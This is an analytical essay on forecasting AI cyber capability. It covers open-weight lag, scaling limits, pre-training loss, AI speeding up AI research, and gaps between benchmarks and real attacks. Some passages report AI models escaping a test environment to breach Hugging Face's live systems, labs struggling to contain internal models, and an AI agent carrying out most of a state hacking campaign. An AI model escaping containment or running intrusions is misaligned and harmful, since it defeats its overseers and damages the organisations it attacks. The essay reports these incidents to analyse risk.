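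Skilled defenders can adopt a new model within weeks, even if it isn't the best one. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, released the month before, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article quotes a critic who argues that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That could apply to AI models too, but the argument is about tactics and doesn't measure how often attackers change models.

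Known attacks have used both closed and open models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using a commercial coding agent against about 30 organisations. The group got into a few of them, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither case shows how long attackers keep using an old model before switching.

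Cost gives attackers a reason to use weaker models. AISI calculated that one full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 70 would be

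$$1 - 0.97^{70} \approx 88\%$$

The 3% is an invented figure, and the calculation fails if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far on the office-network range as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so many cheap attempts might still have achieved nothing. Against an easier target, the cheap model could still be the sensible choice after much better ones had come out.

### Which claim does a cyber forecast need?

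A forecast of attacks doesn't need every release to beat the one before. It needs the best cyber ability that attackers can use to keep rising, and it needs estimates of how fast it rises and how late it reaches them. For attackers who depend on open-weight models, a simple version is

$$A(t) = F(t - L)$$

Here $F(t)$ is the best cyber ability that any closed model has shown by month $t$, $L$ is the open-weight lag in months, and $A(t)$ is what these attackers can use. A disappointing release doesn't lower $F$. For a group that manages to misuse a frontier model directly, $L$ is close to zero.

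If time horizons double every $T$ months and open-weight models lag by $L$ months, the closed frontier's horizon is $2^{L/T}$ times as long as the open-weight one. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a 4-month lag gives a ratio of 1.8 and a 7-month lag gives 2.8. The three-month difference in lag changes when open-weight models reach any given ability by three months, however long the forecast. For example, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in June 2027 with a 7-month lag, or in September with the 10-month lag that AISI sometimes measured in 2025. For a forecast to 2030, these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the doubling time. The bigger risk is that the lag changes, for instance because open-weight developers stop releasing their best models.

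Exceptions to the trend distort forecasts of defence more than forecasts of attack. A bank that patches its systems with a particular model is subject to that model's safeguards and weaknesses, so a record set by another model doesn't help until the bank can use it. A forecast that assumes both sides have the newest model on its release date will therefore be too optimistic about defenders. The bank can avoid losing a skill in an automatic upgrade by testing each new model on a set of its own patching tasks before it switches.

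## What drives the gains, and can it last?

The bank's forecaster can estimate several possible rates of progress from past trends, but she can't tell from them whether developers will still have ways to sustain those rates in four years. So far developers have improved models by training them on more text with more computing power, rewarding them for correct answers, letting them work longer on each task and finding more efficient methods. They now also use AI to help with research. Any of these could stop producing gains, for different reasons and at different times.

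### Larger training runs

Larger models pre-trained on more text usually predict text better, so for years developers could improve their models by buying more chips. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. Developers also benefited from favourable conditions, such as the vast amount of text already in digital form. Some of these conditions will eventually end.

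Money and electricity could quickly limit how much computing developers use for training. Suppose a training run uses $1 billion of computing in 2026, and the developer wants 3.5 times as much every year. By 2030 it needs 150 times as much, which costs $150 billion at today's prices, or about $38 billion if the price of computing halves every two years. Unless chips became more efficient, a cluster that drew 100 megawatts in 2026 would have to draw 15 gigawatts by 2030, about the output of 15 large nuclear reactors.

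Developers could also run short of good text. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for frontier models, a shortage of new data would slow progress more than a shortage of new designs.

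The experiment's result may not hold for large models, because the test models were tiny. Patel and Han point out that large models have room to learn from mediocre text, and that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Developers also train on synthetic (model-generated) text, and the experiment didn't test how much this adds to the supply. Patel and Han think pre-training would stall if it doesn't add much, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

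Observers have announced the end of pre-training before. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pre-training "may be hitting a wall". This fairly described OpenAI's models for most of that year, but not the ones that followed in 2026.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, developers reward a model for successful results. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first models trained heavily with this method to reason. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The faster rise can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because within the same few months developers also began letting models write out their reasoning and use more computation per answer,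 as Epoch AI notes.

Part of the gain may be a one-off benefit of scaling up a new method. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning, then increases the reinforcement learning tenfold three times, to 1,000 units.

| Reinforcement learning | Pre-training | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 100 | 110 | 9% |
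| 100 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is almost free, but the third makes the whole project more than five times as expensive. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget. dprkay (2026) suspects in *dprkay's Shortform* that reinforcement learning's share of training is already so high that doubling it again may be impossible. Developers also need a supply of new tasks that the model can't yet do and that somebody can score reliably.

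Letting a model work longer on each task has a different limit, because the user pays for the extra computation every time. If each doubling of the token budget brings the same improvement, ten such improvements cost about 1,000 times as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168, so a budget 1,000 times larger would be about $170,000. A state might pay that for one valuable target, but a criminal group attacking hundreds of small companies would not.

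### More efficient methods

Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the training computation needed to reach a given ability. Training computation $C$ and the efficiency of the methods $M$ together give what researchers call effective compute:

$$E = C \times M$$

Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, effective compute would still quadruple each year if developers stopped buying chips, so a spending freeze would slow progress but not necessarily stop it.

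This may overstate what better methods can do alone. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and some methods may only work, or only show their value, in very large models. Estimates of efficiency also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Amodei's guess concerns training, while a finding that efficiency improved about threefold a year concerns the cost of using a model. It attributes the threefold improvement mostly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation makes existing abilities cheaper, which matters to attackers on a budget, but it does much less to improve the most capable models.

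### Why did OpenAI's loss fall so fast in 2026?

Outsiders normally can't see how much each source of gains contributes, because they only test the finished model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for pre-training alone. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use pre-training loss as a common measure of progress.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

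$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that predicted every token with complete confidence would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is $e^L$, so OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and the later model 47%.

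OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analyses these figures for METR, calls the acceleration very striking.

A forecast depends heavily on which slope it uses. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A model line would take less than five months to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at the new rate, but 2.7 years at the old one. The new rate is based on only about nine months of models.

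Some of the bend could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Critics also note that newer models train more heavily on code, which would help them on a sample of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, calculated the loss of open-weight models on code, web pages and other text, and the type of text hardly affected his results. This weakens the objection about code, though he couldn't test OpenAI's models.

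Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. Mowshowitz notes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems with a model code-named Spud around March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used spare computing power. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

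The catching-up explanation fits the timing of the bend, which is a reason to use the average rate over the whole period. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. That is nearly three times the old rate and a little over a third of the new one. At the average rate, the loss would take about a year to fall from 0.76 to 0.70.

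### Loss and ability

On 4 December Anthropic responded with its own curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) showed that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026).

Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

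| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3. A sevenfold faster fall in loss is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's finished models are improving seven times as fast.

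Capability indices don't show a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more text before they answer. Index scores include that benefit but the loss doesn't, so a break in one need not appear in the other. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

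The hypothesis matters for cyber forecasts because attackers use finished models, often with large token budgets. If the lower loss mainly lets new models reach the same answers with less text, attacks will get cheaper before they get more capable. AISI's results on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra mostly in time and cost, would fit that pattern, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish it.

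### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Money, chips and data might matter less if AI could do much of the research. METR examined this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that finding rests partly on AECI scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

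*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

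Anthropic was more cautious in its public report in August, writing that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Whether the factor has reached 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI has plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

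A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out why. Let $c$ be the growth rate of training computation and $m$ the growth rate of efficiency, so that effective compute grows at $c + m$. If total growth doubles while $c$ stays the same, the new efficiency growth $m'$ must satisfy

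$$\frac{m'}{m} = \frac{2(c+m) - c}{m} = 2 + \frac{c}{m}$$

If computation and efficiency initially grow equally fast, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally. If that computing power stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Keeping up the pace takes still more labour as the easy ideas run out, which brings her rough estimate to tenfold.

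That estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take about five times the labour, and if it were 0.3, it would take about 39 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which agrees with Cotra's estimate, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Earlier evidence pointed to smaller effects. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, based on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merged each day. He assumed that the code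 was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. AI's contribution could have grown quickly between April and October, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of frontier progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, but almost all of the speedup came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025. Each lab's pace therefore doubled once, and the frontier as a whole never sped up fourfold. If reasoning models explain OpenAI's doubling, Anthropic could have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, with the same effect.

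This explanation is consistent with METR's smaller estimate for all developers combined, and with its view that other factors contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's figures count somewhat against it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, so Anthropic was already making large gains outside pre-training by early 2025. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI.

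Anthropic's progress in 2027 should stay at its new pace or slow down if the recent speedup was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, but it should speed up again if the cause is AI doing more and more of the research. dprkay replotted METR's data and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. The past data cover too few models to show which explanation is right.

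Even if AI does much of the research, a shortage of computing power could limit how much progress speeds up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that the results count against the view that extra labour barely helps without more computing power, but he still finds it plausible that computing power will cap progress at several times its present pace. METR didn't expect a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

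### The case for a slowdown

In early 2026 some forecasters argued that progress would soon return to its earlier, slower pace. METR's software time horizon was then doubling about every three and a half months, compared with seven months over the longer record. The forecasters attributed the speedup to developers scaling up reinforcement learning from a very small base. They expected it to fade in 2026 or 2027, as this training took up a substantial share of the budget. Two years at the faster rate would leave horizons about eleven times as long as the old trend implied. That gain would be permanent, but later growth would be much slower.

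The slowdown hasn't appeared in METR's software results so far. METR's November update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The forecast could still prove right, because it gave the slowdown until 2027 to appear. OpenAI's loss data may explain the delay, since they show pre-training improving again just as gains from reinforcement learning should have begun to fade.

A sceptic can reply that this was another one-off gain. OpenAI gained from reasoning models in 2024, Anthropic may have gained from the same method in late 2025, and OpenAI recovered from its pre-training problems in 2026. Each gain could have come from a method that developers had neglected or failed to scale. Once developers have fully scaled every method they know, progress would depend on how fast they can buy computing power and find new ideas. The argument is plausible, but it can't be used to predict when they will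 reach that point, because nobody knows how many useful methods remain undiscovered.

AI research assistance is also getting expensive. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's data, the top tenth of OpenAI researchers by spending each used at least $7,500 of AI a day by mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Five more doublings would bring that to $240,000 a day per researcher. Even if AI costs OpenAI only a tenth of the list price, spending can't keep doubling at this rate for long, though cheaper models would help.

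Developers also depend on investors, who became much less enthusiastic in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) linked the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. A leading index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

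Falling share prices don't immediately reduce the computing power available, since companies order chips and build data centres years ahead. A long downturn would mainly affect the larger training runs planned for 2028 and later, which fall within the bank's forecast. Revenue could make up for some lost investment. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that frontier AI revenue was growing faster, largely because of Anthropic, but he warned that Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

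### Deliberate restraint

Developers could also choose to slow down while they still had the money and ideas to continue. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to do so. Pachocki made a more specific proposal in November: developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI.

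Kaplan supports shared measures but sees problems with a limit on loss. A developer could change its loss figure by altering how it trains or tests the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A limit would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the wait to find better training methods. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and AI's contribution to research.

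Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss might slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall:

$$\frac{6.9}{13.3} \approx 0.52$$

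The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75%. If the result applies to closed frontier models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a strict limit would at most halve the pace. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers would move people and chips from pre-training to other work. If growth in time horizons also halved, AISI's doubling time for cyber tasks would lengthen from 4.7 months to about nine.

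Companies can also limit their restraint to public releases. In late November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some staff wanted training to stop, while others thought the problem was fixable. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

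Keeping models internal would limit the capabilities that ordinary attackers and defenders can buy, but developers could still use their unreleased models for research, and thieves or foreign intelligence services would have more reason to steal them. Open-weight developers could also keep closing the gap with the public frontier. Six months without a new public model would therefore not be enough for a forecaster to conclude that progress has stopped.

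### Forecasts of the pace

Expert forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different milestones. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

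Forecasts of AI automating its own development give much earlier dates. In February 2026 Kwa published a simplified version of a model by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Kwa's version predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. The original *AI 2027* scenario was far faster, and Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings at Anthropic are several months ahead of even that scenario. In November Cotra calculated that simply extrapolating the acceleration would lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Davidson was less convinced than the AI Futures Project seemed to be that progress would keep accelerating.

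The institute's poll and Kwa's model both predate OpenAI's loss data and METR's assessment, so they can't reflect the evidence that changed several researchers' minds in November. None of these forecasts gives the probability that cyber capability will stall before 2030. The late dates in the institute's poll don't imply a stall, because a few hard-to-automate occupations could delay that milestone for decades while AI's hacking ability kept doubling.

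## Do gains on tests carry over to real attacks?

Better models will cost the bank money only if somebody uses them to attack it and succeeds, so its forecaster needs to know how closely real attacks follow test scores. Models can improve for years without a matching rise in losses if attackers can't get them or have no use for them, or if defenders stop the attacks. Losses can also rise while the best scores stay flat, as older models spread to more criminals.

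### Between a score and a break-in

Most tests don't include defenders, and even Zero Energy had nobody watching for intruders. AISI concluded from its work on Claude Mythos Preview that the model could exploit systems with weak security, but left testing on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response for later.

An invented example shows how much defenders can matter. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and a model completes each one 99% of the time. With nobody watching, the whole attack succeeds about 74% of the time. Now suppose that at every step defenders also have a 3% chance of noticing the intruder and stopping the attack:

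$$(0.99 \times 0.97)^{30} \approx 30\%$$

A better model could recover much of that loss by taking fewer steps. With ten steps, the attack would succeed about 67% of the time. The steps in a real attack aren't independent, and a slow security team may notice an intruder without stopping the attack, so the example can't be used to estimate the odds on any particular network.

Real networks are also messier than simulated ones, with old software, cloud services and undocumented changes. A failed attempt in a test only wastes tokens, but on a live network it may crash a machine the attacker needs or set off an alarm.

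An attacker also has to either get around the safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests, steal the model, or wait for an open-weight one. Price is a smaller obstacle, since the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy would deter few ransomware crews.

No test measures whether anyone wants to attack or can profit from it. A criminal group has to choose victims, negotiate with them and turn the proceeds into money it can spend. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees a similar gap in ordinary software work. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects people to keep doing the parts of a job that are hard to specify as tasks, which would limit how fast the whole job gets done. The comparison is imperfect because a criminal's code may need to work only once, while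 a company has to maintain its code for years.

### Thirty-three times too long?

Attackers don't publish their success rates, so forecasters can't compare them with test scores. AI companies, however, have begun to publish success rates for their own research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI does in practice.

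Naam compared two estimates of models' time horizons. One converts their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into the horizons that METR's tests would imply. The other is based on the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At an 80% success rate, with the models matched, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. He also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the whole frontier on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

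He blames much of the gap on how researchers choose benchmark tasks, since tests that a computer can mark tend to leave out messy work. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's figures cover research tasks that its agents completed without anyone stepping in. The first two rows of this table come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two are rough estimates from applying METR's time-horizon formula to those success rates, treating the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

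| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two success rates are barely enough to draw a curve, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. Even so, October's 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months, which supports his argument. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks. Progress was therefore fast on tasks that models complete half the time, but slow on tasks they complete often enough for users to rely on them.

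OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated, which may account for some of the improvement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models. If agents did only these two kinds of work, and the share of checks rose from 30% to 60%, overall success would rise from 41% to 57% with no change in the model.

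The measurement is also uncertain. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report from September, explains that an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and that the charts left out uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

One of three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that Epoch AI's index may not be the ideal measure. Converting an index score into hours adds error, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours on its older tasks unreliable. But even if the converted horizons were three times too long, the ratio would still be 11 rather than 33.

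Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could explain part of the ratio of 133, which uses the whole frontier, but not the ratio of 33, which uses matched models. Naam points out that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI, and its figures don't allow a direct comparison. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but "led" means completing most of a task under human supervision.

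The objection about impossible tasks is harder to dismiss. Benchmark designers try to use tasks that somebody can do, while a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that doesn't exist. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect model succeeds only 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon is almost useless to a forecaster. If a tenth are impossible, the model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope implied by METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that higher requirement would halve the 80% horizon but shorten the 50% horizon by only about a fifth. Impossible requests could explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly moved, but they would explain a 33-fold gap only if they made up close to a fifth of all requests.

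### Does the gap apply to hacking?

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If cyber work had the same gap and it stayed constant, real attacks would trail AISI's trend by about two years. If the gap kept widening, as Naam argues, the delay would grow too.

Nobody has shown that the ratio applies to cyber work, and there are reasons to expect a different one. A computer can often confirm that a break-in worked, whereas research takes judgement, which Kinniment and colleagues found to be a weak point. A criminal who attacks hundreds of companies can also accept many failures, so the 80% horizon matters little to him. A spy with a single well-guarded target needs reliability as much as OpenAI's researchers do and also faces people trying to stop him, so for him the ratio could be higher than 33.

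The forecaster therefore shouldn't divide every cyber horizon by 33, but she also shouldn't assume that a model with an eight-hour horizon can reliably do eight hours of an intruder's work on the bank's network.

### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Officials in several countries met banks to discuss the risk. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that many security specialists were calmer. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities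 would carry over to real-world use.

In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on finding flaws and exploiting them, treating the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. This is good evidence of a jump in test results, though the wide interval leaves the size of the jump uncertain.

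The evidence on finding flaws comes from real software, but it is harder to interpret. Across 21 major organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had just begun Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to search their software. Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

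The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview searched the code. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. One unusually well-checked library can't represent all software, but the result suggests that some of the spring's discoveries came from searching code that nobody had searched with AI before.

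Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. Both reduce the human work per flaw, so they could help a small security team a good deal. They could help attackers too, but the count of recorded vulnerabilities can't show that, because it measures flaws that defenders found and that somebody can now patch.

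### What AI did and what people did

In a few incidents, models have done large parts of an intrusion outside a test range. The clearest deliberate case is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the AI explored networks, broke into systems and chose many of its next steps without waiting for an operator. People set the strategy, built the software that let the model act and directed the final removal of data.

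The campaign also shows that harm can depend only loosely on a model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's newest model that September, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks. A skilled group with good software around the model could still use it, or an older model, for most of the tactical work in a long campaign. Guru and colleagues found that the group used 30 attack techniques, no more than several low-risk users they studied, and attribute its success to how it linked those techniques.

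Nobody appears to have intended the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an AI agent of unknown origin. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems, carrying out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July and lists GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model among the systems allegedly involved.

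The models carried out the break-in themselves, though people set up the test and its inadequate containment. This is stronger evidence than success on a cyber range that the ability carries over to real attacks, because the target was a working company with its own defenders. But those defenders eventually defeated the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with first revealing it. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. One breach can't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many comparable systems the models would have failed to enter.

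AI's role is much less clear in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, which the FBI blamed on North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation described how the hackers prepared for months and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI.

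If Segal is right, people did most of the hacking and AI was a weakness in the victim's systems. A more capable model might have helped the hackers little, and a company with fewer AI tools might have been safer. A database that tagged incidents as "involving AI" would group the theft with the espionage campaign, although the two have very different implications for how model capability affects attacks.

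### Faster attacks and uncertain causes

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has some of the best data on real breaches. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of its investigations in 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11. On average, attackers exploited flaws an estimated seven days before a patch came out. Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and pass their access to others, who carry out the ransomware attack or other damage. The median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

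That is a speed-up of more than 1,300-fold, but the fact that AI capability rose over the same period doesn't show that AI caused it. Kutscher's simpler explanation is that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in, so the second can start at once. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Mandiant's clients aren't a random sample of victims, and these figures measure the timing of attacks rather than their number.

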